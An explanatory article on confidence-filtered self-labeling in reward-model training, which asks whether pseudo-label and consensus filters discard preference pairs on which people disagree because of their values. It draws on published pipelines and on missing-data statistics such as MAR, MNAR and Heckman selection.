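# Confidence-filtered self-labeling and the loss of contested value cases in reward models

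## What is confidence-filtered self-labeling, and what is a contested value case?

Confidence-filtered self-labeling is a way to train a machine-learning model when human labels are scarce. A model learns from a small set of examples labeled by people, then labels a much larger set. Its developers keep only the labels that the model gives a high probability, and train again on the human labels and the kept ones, often for several rounds. Researchers developed the method in image recognition and began applying it to reward models in the early 2020s. Reward models score chatbot answers or robot movements by how much people would probably prefer them.

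Many of the comparisons used to train a reward model have no right label, because people with different values or tastes persistently choose differently. A contested value case is a comparison where the disagreement comes from values. If a model gives its lowest probabilities to exactly these comparisons, a filter on probability will remove them, and the reward model will learn mostly from cases that nobody disputes.

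### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers have no formula for a good answer, so they ask people to compare answers. A person reads a prompt (the user's request) and two candidate answers, and marks the better one. The prompt and the two answers form a preference pair, and the person's choice is its label. A reward model takes one prompt with one answer and returns a single number, called a score. It is usually a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with a small extra layer that outputs the score. After training the reward model, developers use it in place of the human judges and adjust the chatbot until its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

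To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. Each answer has a hidden strength, and the probability that a judge picks answer A over answer B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Another textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), sets the strength equal to e^r, where r is the score, and the formula becomes

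P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it, and equal scores give a probability of 0.5. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) fitted such a model to people's choices between short video clips of an agent's behavior. It compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

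Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss, which training minimizes, is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the gap of 1.5 gives A a probability of 0.82. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.20 and the scores barely move. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.70 and the correction is more than four times as strong.

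The same loss can reflect a split of opinion. Suppose seven of ten people choose A from a pair. The average loss over their ten labels is lowest when the probability of A is exactly 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.85. If they split five to five, the best gap is zero. But if the developers first reduce the ten votes to one majority label, the three dissenting votes are lost, and the loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes majority voting as the standard practice.

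### Pseudo-labels and the threshold

A language model can produce two answers to a prompt at almost no cost. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) point out in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* that having a person judge between them takes time and money. Unlabeled pairs therefore accumulate much faster than labeled ones. Other fields faced this imbalance long ago. Research on semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labeled examples with many unlabeled ones, goes back to the 1960s, according to *DoubleMatch* (2022).

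*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) describes a very simple version of the idea. Each unlabeled image gets a pseudo-label, the class to which the network currently gives the highest probability, and training treats it as the true label. Lee set no confidence threshold and used every unlabeled image. To guard against early mistakes, Lee gave the pseudo-labels no weight at first and raised their weight as training went on. On handwritten digits, with 600 human labels, the error rate fell from 8.57% to 5.03%.

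The threshold became the usual form with Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*. Their method shows the network a lightly altered image, flipped or shifted a little. If the highest class probability reaches 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label, and the network must then predict it from a heavily distorted copy of the same image. If no class reaches 0.95, the image contributes nothing in that step. With 250 human labels the method classified 94.93% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. (Who invented the threshold is a bit of a muddle. Sohn and colleagues credit Lee, whose paper does not contain one, and *DoubleMatch* credits a slightly earlier method called UDA.)

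For preference pairs, let p be the probability that the reward model gives to answer A. The model's confidence is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, and the filter keeps the pair if the confidence reaches the threshold. Some researchers instead keep a fixed share of pairs with the widest gaps between the two scores, as Afzali and colleagues did in one experiment. Under Bradley–Terry, both measures rank the pairs in the same order. A confidence threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of 1.39, and a threshold of 0.95 to a gap of 2.94, so the pair above with a gap of 1.5 would pass at 0.8 but fail at 0.95.

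Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, applied this rule to a Bradley–Terry reward model for simulated robots, with thresholds of 0.99 and 0.999. They filtered because low-confidence pseudo-labels can be wrong, and wrong labels can badly damage what the reward model learns. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, extended the method to language models under the name SSRM. They also argued that a model retrained on all of its own labels would end up no better than it began. Lee's results on digits seem to conflict with that argument, since Lee used all of the labels and the error still fell.

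The argument that filtering keeps out wrong labels is sound when labels can be wrong. In the robot benchmarks of Park and colleagues, a script computed every preference from a known reward function, so there was no room for judges to disagree. Handwritten digits are similar. If a network gives a smudged digit a 55% chance of being a 4, its uncertainty reflects missing information, because the writer meant one particular digit. But if 55% of people favor answer A in a preference pair, a probability of 0.55 is correct, and the filter will still discard the pair because that probability is too close to 0.5.

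### Four reasons for a probability near one half

Nobody can tell from the probability alone which of these situations holds. A model's "doubt" means only that the probability is near 0.5, which can have at least four different causes. Zhang and colleagues studied comparisons on which human annotators had disagreed, and they give examples of three of these causes.

Some pairs are hard because finding the answer that people would accept on reflection takes skill. For example, one prompt asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, and one of the answers offers the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers instead. A mathematician would reject that answer, but an annotator without the background can judge it by little more than its tone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that labelers may reward a confident manner even when the answer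 is wrong.

Other prompts leave out important information. One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a well-known database program. One answer describes in prose how robust and scalable it is. The other shows the program's command prompt, with a question about what comes next. Both are fair readings of the request, and asking the user one question would settle which was right.

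People also disagree about some pairs even when they understand both the request and the answers. For example, a user asks which concepts to build into a video game whose objective is to overthrow the US government. One answer is a refusal, and the other calls the question fascinating and starts answering it. Someone who sees this as a game like any other will find the refusal silly, while someone who thinks a chatbot should stay well away from political violence will find it prudent. Neither has made a mistake that more time or a clearer prompt would correct. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the same divide among annotators, some of whom favor strict refusals while others like a helpful redirection.

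Finally, the model may have seen too few pairs of the kind. For example, a reward model trained almost entirely on English conversations may give nearly equal scores to two Icelandic answers, one fluent and one garbled, even though any speaker of Icelandic would choose between them at once. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) notes that reward models are especially uncertain about inputs far from their training data. He and colleagues saw something similar with ordinary pairs. After training on human labels for a quarter of their dataset, one small model gave probabilities close to 0.5 on the remaining pairs. After three rounds of self-training, the probabilities had moved well away from 0.5. The pairs had not changed, so the early uncertainty came largely from the model.

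Statisticians similarly distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data can shrink it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels, which more data of the same kind can't remove. The unfamiliar Icelandic pair is an epistemic case, and the hard mathematical pair mostly is too. The database prompt and the video game are aleatoric cases. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, explains that the usual Bradley–Terry setup assumes each answer has one fixed score and all randomness in the labels works like the toss of a weighted coin. Under that assumption, a lasting split between two groups of people looks the same as one person's indecision.

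Comparing several models can provide information that a threshold on one model's probability does not use. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models in the same way on the same roughly 50,000 pairs and found that they scored identical answers differently, partly because the data were limited. If such models disagree, the training is at least partly responsible, but if they all return 0.5, a real dispute is a better guess.

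### What makes a case contested

Of these four situations, only the video game is a contested value case, meaning that informed people disagree about it, keep disagreeing, and do so because their values or tastes differ. All three conditions are necessary because annotators often disagree for poorer reasons.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists several reasons a label may not express a real preference. Annotators under time pressure rely on superficial features, unsure annotators have to pick something anyway, and ratings of greetings and routine facts express no preference at all. Such labels, which the annotator would withdraw on a second look, are noise, and nothing is lost by discarding them. Vague instructions cause a different problem, because two people with the same values may still interpret "helpful" differently. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator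 disagreement, distinguishes random variation from systematic variation. Only systematic variation has a structure that a model could learn, and contested cases belong to this category.

Tastes and values both produce stable disagreement, but the stakes differ. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift and receives one answer of 356 words and another of 53. People have settled and differing preferences about that, but the choice matters little. The stakes are higher when a user asks for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, and one answer rejects the premise while the other supplies a list. Disagreement over this second prompt also has several causes: part of it is moral, part may concern what "physically" covers, and part is a factual matter of what harms an animal. A real dataset will contain many such mixed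 cases, so any count of contested cases depends on which ones the researcher chooses to include.

OpenAI built the CoVal dataset around questions of this type. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked several answers to each prompt, and OpenAI presents the dataset as a tool for understanding disagreement rather than for finding a single correct answer. Confidence-filtered self-labeling, by contrast, treats each pair it keeps as having exactly one winner.

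### Four claims inside one worry

The worry that confidence filtering loses contested value cases bundles together four claims:

1. The filter drops the pairs about which the model is in doubt.
2. Those pairs are, to a large extent, the contested ones.
3. A reward model trained without them scores answers differently.
4. The difference makes the reward model worse.

The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others, and they call for different kinds of evidence in the first place.

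The rule itself excludes doubtful pairs, at least within one round, but how many it excludes and for how long are open questions. Sohn and colleagues observed that few predictions clear the threshold early in training and more do so later, which they saw as a useful progression from easy examples to harder ones. A contested pair could return in the same way, but only once the model assigns one side a probability of, say, 0.95, and the training data would then record the pair as a clear win for that side.

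Whether the pairs a model is unsure about are also contested pairs depends on how closely its confidence tracks human disagreement. The model may be unsure mostly about hard or unfamiliar pairs, in which case the filter removes few disputed ones. It may also be confident about disputed pairs, in which case the filter keeps them with one side's answer as the label, and the dispute looks like agreement in the data. Testing how well confidence tracks disagreement requires pairs that several people have judged independently.

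It is also uncertain how much discarding such pairs changes a model. The original human labels still contain some disputes, and the model may retain what it learned from them. But the Bradley–Terry loss adjusts the scores in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the losing answer. A pseudo-label at 0.95 has a weight of 0.05, while one at 0.55 has a weight of 0.45, nine times as much. The discarded pairs are therefore the ones that would have moved the scores most. To isolate their effect, an experimenter has to compare a model trained without them to one trained without an equal number of randomly chosen pairs.

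Whether the change is for the worse depends on the purpose of the reward model and on the alternative. A test with one correct answer per pair can't detect the loss of disputes, which may even appear as an improvement. Someone who wants scores to reflect the spread of opinion will judge the same model more harshly. But that person has no reason to prefer the unfiltered method either, since it treats a near-tie at 0.55 as settled. The comparison that could show a disadvantage of the filter is with human labels for those pairs, or with labels that record the 0.55 itself.

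## How do reward-model pipelines filter, and how much do they discard?

The share of pairs that a confidence filter discards depends on the threshold and on the model's confidence. In SSRM, He and colleagues' 2024 self-training method, the filter rejected between 53% and 92% of the unlabeled pairs in each round. Most newer pipelines reject a smaller share. Several also reject pairs for reasons other than low confidence, and the effect on contested cases differs from rule to rule.

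### The SSRM loop

SSRM uses the usual self-training loop. The model trains on the labeled pairs, predicts the better answer in every unlabeled pair, keeps the predictions with a probability of at least 0.8, and trains again on the labeled pairs and the kept predictions.

Most of the models in the study read the prompt with both answers and reply with the letter A or B, whereas a Bradley–Terry model scores each answer separately. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to the letter it chooses. The labels are hard, so a pair that passes the filter at 0.81 is recorded as just as clear a win as one that passes at 0.99.

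In each round, the method empties the list of kept pairs and filters the whole unlabeled set again, so a pair rejected in one round can be kept in a later one, and vice versa. Only the labels carry over between rounds. Training restarts from the same initial model each time because several passes over the same data tend to cause overfitting.

That explains why He and colleagues expected no gain from keeping every pseudo-label. A new model trained to reproduce all of the old model's picks will also reproduce its mistakes. With a filter, the new model is trained only on the picks most likely to be right and has to generalize from them to the rest.

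Two of the three models trained on a mixture of eight public datasets with about 700,000 pairs. All of these pairs had labels, but the researchers hid most of the labels. Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, received labels for a quarter of the data (175,000 pairs). Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, received labels for a sixteenth (43,750). The third model, PairRM, was already a reward model, so it received no labels and trained itself on a separate collection of 990,000 pairs.

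The scores below come from RewardBench, a test of 2,985 prompts that each have one chosen and one rejected answer. A model that guesses at random scores about 50%.

| Model | Stage | Pseudo-labels kept | Share of unlabeled pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Visible labels only | – | – | 52.4 |
| | Round 1 | 135,000 | 26% | 55.3 |
| | Round 2 | 231,000 | 44% | 62.2 |
| | Round 3 | 228,000 | 43% | 62.5 |
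| | All labels visible | – | – | 65.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Visible labels only | – | – | 68.8 |
| | Round 1 | 51,000 | 8% | 79.0 |
| | Round 2 | 247,000 | 38% | 82.8 |
| | Round 3 | 308,000 | 47% | 84.2 |
| | All labels visible | – | – | 86.2 |
| PairRM | Before self-training | – | – | 58.0 |
| | Round 1 | 153,000 | 15% | 68.7 |
| | Round 2 | 198,000 | 20% | 69.0 |
| | Round 3 | 281,000 | 28% | 70.1 |

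The Gemma and Llama counts follow from the size of each training set and the percentage of pseudo-labels in it. For Gemma's first round, the paper gives 310,000 pairs and 43.5%. It gives the size of the full dataset as 700,000 pairs in most places but 770,000 in the Gemma results. The larger figure is probably an error, because the 175,000 visible labels are exactly a quarter of 700,000. If it were right, Gemma would have kept 23%, 39% and 38% of the unlabeled pairs in successive rounds. With either figure, Gemma kept roughly a quarter at first and about two fifths later.

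The method works well on average scores. Self-training gave Gemma about three quarters of the improvement that all the hidden labels would have brought, and Llama almost nine tenths. Llama scored about as well as it did with four times as many visible labels and no self-training (83.7). But Gemma gained nothing on one category, harder chat questions, and part of Llama's gain lies in a range where the test is not very informative. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench often brought no improvement on newer tests.

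The paper by He and colleagues does not break down the rejected pairs by topic, source or accuracy, although the hidden labels would have let them check every one. After its initial training, Gemma was underconfident, meaning that its picks matched the hidden labels more often than its probabilities implied. The first round must therefore have discarded many pairs that Gemma would have labeled correctly, and some of the later rise in the share of pairs kept came from Gemma gaining confidence.

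The visible labels stay in the training data, along with any disputes they record, but their share shrinks. By the third round they made up 43% of Gemma's training data and 12% of Llama's, while PairRM's never included any. In the worst case, where every contested pair fails the threshold, such pairs would be about an eighth as common in Llama's training data as in the original mixture, though some will probably pass.

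### A threshold that discards nothing

A threshold on a reward doesn't always filter data. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) presents SSPO, a method for a different kind of unlabeled data, single answers with nothing to compare them to. SSPO trains the chatbot directly, without a separate reward model. An answer's score is the average log-probability that the chatbot gives to its words, times a constant.

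At each training step SSPO looks at the scores of winning and losing answers in the labeled pairs and estimates how the two groups are distributed. It then looks for the threshold δ that would put the fewest of them on the wrong side, by minimizing

P(win) · P(score < δ | win) + P(lose) · P(score > δ | lose).

An unlabeled answer that scores above δ becomes a winner, and any other becomes a loser. Lee and colleagues call these labels high-confidence, but their algorithm labels every answer, however close its score is to δ. Answers near the threshold even influence training more than the others, because the loss gradient is half its maximum at δ and close to zero for a winner far above it.

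This rule keeps contested cases but labels each one a winner or a loser, even an answer that half of all readers would like and half would dislike. The method also measures answers to unrelated prompts against the same δ, whereas a Bradley–Terry comparison depends only on the gap between two answers to the same prompt. An answer could therefore become a loser partly because its prompt tends to produce low scores.

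A Mistral model trained with SSPO on 611 labeled pairs and 20,786 unlabeled answers reached a win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. SSRM reached 14.9% with its usual threshold of 0.8. With Llama 3 and the same number of labels, the two methods tied. These results are weak evidence against filtering because the methods differ in many other ways. For example, SSRM needs pairs, so the researchers had to generate a second answer to each unlabeled prompt.

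### A filter on the check instead of the training data

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, apply the confidence filter in yet another place. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which also trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. All of their training pairs are labeled, but they deliberately reversed 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels. A small additional network assigns each pair a weight and should learn to give the reversed pairs lower ones.

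The small network needs a signal that its weights are helping. Qu and colleagues get one without clean labels by translating prompts into Chinese and back into English. The wording changes but the meaning should not, so the chatbot's preference between the two answers should stay the same. The preference under the original prompt serves as the pseudo-label, but only if the probability of answer A is at least 0.60 or at most 0.40. This check excludes pairs in between, but they stay in the training data.

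To see how many pairs pass, the researchers used a model trained on the original labels:

| Confidence threshold | Summaries: share kept | Summaries: match with recorded label | Dialogues: share kept | Dialogues: match with recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 85% | 80% | 77% | 71% |
| 0.60 | 71% | 83% | 56% | 76% |
| 0.70 | 45% | 88% | 28% | 84% |

The summaries condense Reddit posts. The dialogues come from a dataset that Anthropic collected to make chatbots helpful and harmless, and they lose more pairs than the summaries at every threshold. Values may explain the difference, since they probably matter more in a choice about harmlessness than in a choice between two summaries, but noisier labels or a weaker model would have the same effect.

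Subtracting one row from the next gives the agreement rate for pairs just below the cutoff. Among pairs with a confidence between 0.55 and 0.60, the pseudo-label matched the recorded label about 60% of the time for dialogue and about 66% for summaries. The model's low confidence in these pairs was warranted, since the recorded labels often differed from its pseudo-labels. Each pair has only one recorded label, so the reason for the mismatches is unknown.

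Raising the threshold did not always improve results. On summaries with 20% of the labels reversed, the method won 62% of its comparisons with standard DPO at a threshold of 0.60, but only 51% at 0.70. On dialogues with the same noise level, 0.70 worked best.

For contested cases, the weights may matter more than the filter. The small network tends to give more weight to pairs whose labels better match what the chatbot has already learned. In the summary experiment with 20% noise, the average weight was 0.72 for intact pairs and 0.33 for reversed ones, as intended. But a sincere minority opinion also goes against what the chatbot has learned, and the network cannot distinguish it from a reversed label.

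### When people have to agree

A confidence filter works on pairs that no person has judged, while a consensus filter on human labels removes pairs that several people have judged and disagreed on. The consensus filter therefore removes disputed pairs whether or not any model's confidence tracks the disagreement.

Several people rated each answer in HelpSteer2, a preference dataset that Nvidia released in 2024, and the public release left out samples with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues, who were outside Nvidia, later used the individual ratings to study why annotators disagree.

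Even a mild consensus rule can distort the balance of opinion. Suppose a developer has three people label each pair of answers and keeps only the pairs with unanimous labels. If 95% of people favor one answer, three random annotators will all agree 86% of the time. If 70% favor it, they will all agree only 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37). Among the 70–30 pairs that are kept, 93% carry the majority's label and 7% the minority's. A reward model trained on them would learn something close to a 93–7 split.

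Other developers instead drop near ties. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models describes annotators using a four-level scale to rate how much better the chosen answer was. Meta trained its reward model on pairs from the top two levels and discarded pairs of similar answers. This rule removes pairs on which an individual annotator had only a weak preference. If two annotators had strong and opposite views about a refusal, both of their labels would be kept. The rule therefore removes many trivial choices but may keep the angrier disputes.

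Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, applied a similar rule to votes from Music Arena, a website where people compare two pieces of generated music. They removed failed generations, ties and votes that both pieces were bad, leaving 1,340 of 2,800 records. Their reason was that users may have different thresholds for calling a tie. The votes are part of a test for reward models, not training data. But without ties, that part of the test can't penalize a model for being too sure about pieces that listeners find equally good.

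### When machines have to agree

Ma and colleagues used Qwen3-Omni, a language model that accepts audio, to judge their training data. It compared the two pieces of music in each pair on sound quality and on how well each followed the instructions. Language models used as judges are often sensitive to order, and this one was more likely to pick a piece when it came second. On sound quality, the same set of pieces won 52% of comparisons when placed first and 59% when placed second.

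The researchers therefore had the judge compare every pair twice, once in each order, and kept a verdict only if it was the same both times. Of 129,545 pairs, 89% passed on sound quality and 91% on instructions. About 110,000 passed on both, so the rule discarded around 15%. Pairs that the judge called a tie both times also passed, but the researchers then left them out of training. Almost a quarter of the verdicts kept on instructions were ties, so the two rules together removed at least 30% of the original pairs from that part of the training.

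The rule only checks whether one judge gives the same verdict when the order changes, so it can keep verdicts that many people would disagree with. On a separate test of 500 pairs, Qwen3-Omni matched the human verdict on sound quality only 60% of the time. When other annotators judged those pairs again, they matched the original labels about 75% of the time. If people disagree about the training pairs to a similar extent, a filter that removes 15% of them must keep many disputed pairs.

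The largest pipeline of this kind produced Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of open reward models. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained their main models on 26 million. The pipeline dropped the other 14 million because their existing labels clashed with the judgment of other models, not because of low confidence. To pass the final check, a label had to agree with a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs, and also with either the best general reward model or a group of language-model judges.

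The pipeline's probability threshold is 0.5, so it only tests whether the reward model agrees with the recorded label. A near tie passes if the model gives the labeled preference a probability of 0.51. An earlier stage, which covered about a million pairs, did the opposite of confidence filtering. For each human-verified pair the reward model got wrong, the pipeline fetched up to eight similar pairs for labeling. For each pair the model got right, the pipeline fetched fewer as the model's confidence rose, from four at a probability of 0.55 to one at 0.95.

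The clash rule can still erase a dispute. If 60% of people prefer a refusal and 40% prefer a helpful answer, 1,000 similar pairs with one person's label on each would contain 600 labels for refusing and 400 against. A reward model that has learned this split correctly gives refusal a probability of 0.6. If the other judges also favor refusal, all 400 dissenting labels clash with them and are discarded, leaving only the 600 labels for refusing.

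Liu and colleagues also swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the discarded pairs and added them to the training data of an experimental model. Its average score on seven tests rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the discarded labels were plainly wrong. In the imaginary example, however, swapping the answers would make the vote 1,000 to 0 by counting 400 people for the side they rejected.

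Most of the 14 million discarded labels must have come from machines, because all pairs with original human labels went into the earlier stage, which used only about a million pairs. Discarding a machine's label does not remove a person's opinion. The researchers acknowledge that they did not rigorously check the discarded pool, that not everything in it is wrong or useless, and that their strict instructions to annotators may miss minority preferences. In the earlier stage, they had language models rate how controversial each pair was. Applying the same rating to the discarded pairs would show whether the pipeline drops controversial cases more often than others.

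### What is on record about the discarded pairs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose less than these research groups do. They have not published the thresholds, the rules for ties or the number of discarded pairs for the reward models behind their current systems, so outsiders can't tell whether they filter by confidence at all, or what such a filter removes.

For the methods with published figures, the record looks like this:

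| Method | Signal | Threshold | Share discarded | Examination of discarded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRM (He and colleagues) | Model's probability for its own pick | 0.8 | 53–92% per round | No breakdown |
| SSPO (Lee and colleagues) | Score of a single answer | Recalculated during training | None | Not applicable |
| Meta-reweighted DPO (Qu and colleagues) | Model's probability for either answer | At least 0.60 or at most 0.40 | 29% of summaries and 44% of dialogues, from the consistency check only | Indirect: match with recorded labels at three thresholds |
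| Machine-labeled music pairs (Ma and colleagues) | One judge, asked in both orders | Same verdict twice | About 15%, before the removal of ties | Counts only |
| Music Arena votes (Ma and colleagues) | Human vote | A clear winner | 52%, including failed generations | No breakdown |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Liu and colleagues) | Agreement of the existing label with reward models and machine judges | Same side | 35% | Reuse with reversed labels, but no rigorous check |

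## When does dropping uncertain cases bias what a model learns?

Whether dropping uncertain cases biases a model depends on how those cases differ from the rest and whether the dataset records that difference. Discarding a twentieth of the data can spoil a model, even though discarding half sometimes causes no bias. Statisticians worked out the main distinctions between kinds of missing data in the 1970s, and these apply to preference labels with little change. Based on these distinctions, the common complaint that confidence filters make labels "missing not at random" seems mostly wrong. The filters have other faults that matter more for contested cases.

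### Three kinds of missing label

For a given preference pair, let x be the text (the prompt and both answers), y the label a particular person would give it, and r an indicator that is 1 if the dataset contains that label and 0 if it doesn't. The kinds of missingness differ in what the probability of r = 1 depends on.

Labels are missing completely at random (MCAR) if that probability is the same for every pair and every person. A developer who draws a quarter of the pairs by lottery, and has people label only those, creates this kind of gap. Labels are missing at random (MAR) if the probability depends on recorded information such as the text, but not on the label once that information is fixed:

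P(r = 1 | x, y) = P(r = 1 | x).

Labels are missing at random (MAR) if whether they are missing depends only on data we observe. For example, annotators who earn a fixed sum per label may skip pairs with long answers, whichever answer they would have picked. In all other cases, labels are missing not at random (MNAR). This happens when the label itself affects whether it is missing. For example, some people who would prefer the helpful answer to a question about explosives may skip the pair because they are embarrassed to say so, while people who prefer the refusal label it.

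"At random" is an unfortunate name, because a dataset without a single long answer can still be MAR. The term comes from Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*. (The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* credits Rubin with all three categories, but Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that the 1976 paper does not mention MCAR.)

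Rubin asked when an analyst may ignore the process that removed the data. For a model trained to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, MAR is enough, and Sportisse, Schmutz and colleagues (2023), in *Are labels informative in semi-supervised learning?*, show why in a few lines. Let θ stand for the model's parameters. A labeled pair contributes log P(r = 1 | x, y) + log p(y | x; θ) to the quantity that training maximizes. An unlabeled pair contributes

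log Σ_y P(r = 0 | x, y) · p(y | x; θ),

where the sum runs over both possible labels. Under MAR, the first factor is the same for both labels and moves outside the sum. The model's two probabilities remain inside, and they add up to 1 for any θ. The unlabeled pair therefore has no influence on θ, and the developer can train on the labeled pairs alone. Under MNAR the first factor stays inside the sum, and ignoring it biases the model.

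Suppose 100 people look at the same pair, and 60 prefer the refusal and 40 the helpful answer. If half of each group skips the pair, the labels split 30 to 20, so support for refusing is still 60%. If half of the people who prefer the helpful answer skip it and everyone else labels it, the labels split 60 to 20, and support for refusing appears to be 75%. All 80 labels belong to the same text, so no analysis of the text can reveal the shift. A developer who knew the skipping rate could count each of the 20 labels twice and recover the 60–40 split. This correction, called inverse-probability weighting, counts each label as one divided by its probability of being recorded. That probability is hard to find. Sportisse and colleagues estimate it by assuming that it depends only on the label, and they note that testing whether labels are missing not at random (MNAR) is itself hard.

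### Selection as an omitted variable

Economists met the same problem in wage data. A survey contains wages only for women who work, but the analyst wants to know what any woman in the population could earn. Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, treats the gap as an ordinary omitted-variable problem, the error of leaving a relevant factor out of a regression. In simplified notation the model has two equations:

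y = βx + u

s = γz + v, with y recorded only if s > 0.

The first equation describes the wage and the second the tendency to work. The terms u and v are the parts that the recorded variables x and z leave unexplained. Among the women who work, the average wage is βx + E(u | v > −γz). If u and v are independent, the second term is zero, and the missing wages only make the estimates less precise. If they are related, the term varies with z, and leaving it out of the regression can cause its effect to be attributed to other variables. For example, having children may seem to lower a woman's wage when it only affects whether she works.

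In Heckman's two-step remedy, the analyst uses the full sample to estimate each woman's probability of working, then calculates the omitted term from that probability and adds it to the regression. If u and v are normally distributed and v has a variance of 1, the term is proportional to φ(γz)/Φ(γz), where φ is the normal density and Φ(γz) is the probability of working. The term shrinks toward zero as that probability approaches 1.

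Selection does not always bias estimates where one would expect. Heckman (1977) tested for selection bias in estimates from a 1967 survey of women aged 30 to 44. The bias was important in the estimates of labor supply, but he found little evidence of it in the estimates of hourly wages.

For preference labels, u is the part of a person's choice that the text does not predict, such as the influence of their values or profession. v is anything outside the text that affects whether their label reaches the dataset. In the explosives example, u and v are related because the same attitude shapes both the choice and the decision to skip. Selection can also come from the analyst rather than the people in the sample, as the working paper notes, and a confidence filter is selection by the analyst.

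### Why a confidence filter is formally MAR

A confidence filter uses only the model's probability for a pair. If two people want opposite answers to the same prompt, the filter would keep the pair for both or drop it for both. Dropping disputed pairs does not by itself make the data missing not at random (MNAR), because the rate at which people disagree differs from any one person's label. The rate is a property of the pair, and a model can try to predict it from the text.

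The probability of being kept therefore depends on x alone, as MAR requires. The model learned its predictions from other pairs' labels, but those labels are in the dataset, and MAR allows missingness to depend on anything recorded. The text and the current model fully determine whether a pair passes, so the filter has no v in Heckman's terms, and the omitted term is zero.

MAR selection can still change the mix of cases a great deal. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026) trained a network to sort photographs of the sky into seven categories and kept pseudo-labels with a probability of at least 0.95. The filter used only the images. Between 95% and 98% of the kept pseudo-labels were correct, depending on the number of human labels. But the kept images leaned toward the easier categories, and scenes with mixed cloud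 were under-represented.

The same thing happens if a filter drops disputed pairs. Average agreement is higher among the kept pairs, even though opinion on each pair is as divided as before.

### Overlap

If data are missing at random (MAR), a correction based on x is legitimate, but it also requires overlap (or positivity), which means that every kind of case has some chance of being kept. A confidence filter violates this condition because it sets the probability of being kept to either 0 or 1. Inverse-probability weighting divides by that probability, so a dropped pair would need a weight of 1/0.

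A developer could restore low-confidence pairs to their original share of the training data by keeping a random tenth of them, paying people to label those, and counting each one ten times. If the filter drops them all, reweighting can't restore them, because it only changes the balance among the confident pairs.

*Reliable Semi-Supervised Learning when Labels are Missing at Random* (Liu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the data form two clusters that do not correspond to the two classes, and the labels cover only part of the space. Self-training fills in the rest and becomes severely overconfident there, even though the labels are missing at random. A confidence filter offers little protection there, because wrong predictions can have high confidence.

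In most pipelines, the overlap problem is less severe than the weight of 1/0 suggests, because it affects only the pseudo-labeled additions. The original human labels usually stay in the training data, and if people labeled a random sample of pairs, that sample contains disputed ones. PairRM had no such labels. A pair that SSRM drops in one round can also return in a later one.

### When the selection does depend on people

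A consensus filter is different because it uses the labels themselves. It can keep one pair and drop another with identical text, depending on who judged them. Once the developer deletes the split votes, the remaining labels are MNAR, and a 70–30 dispute can look like 93–7, as in the earlier example with three annotators. The developer can reverse this if they store every vote, but outsiders who receive only the filtered release cannot. Discarding labels that disagree with a model's prediction is also MNAR, because that rule depends on the label too.

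MNAR can also arise from an unrecorded fact about the annotator. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialized questions than other users and also prefer more detailed answers. Suppose 50 doctors and 50 laypeople judge the same pair of answers. If 90% of the doctors and 30% of the laypeople prefer the technical answer, its overall support is 60%. The developer then discards labels that took longer than two minutes, suspecting distraction. Doctors take longer because they check the details, so only 40% of their labels remain, compared with 80% of the laypeople's. The technical answer now has 18 of the 20 remaining doctors' labels and 12 of the 40 remaining laypeople's, so the filter has lowered its support to 50%.

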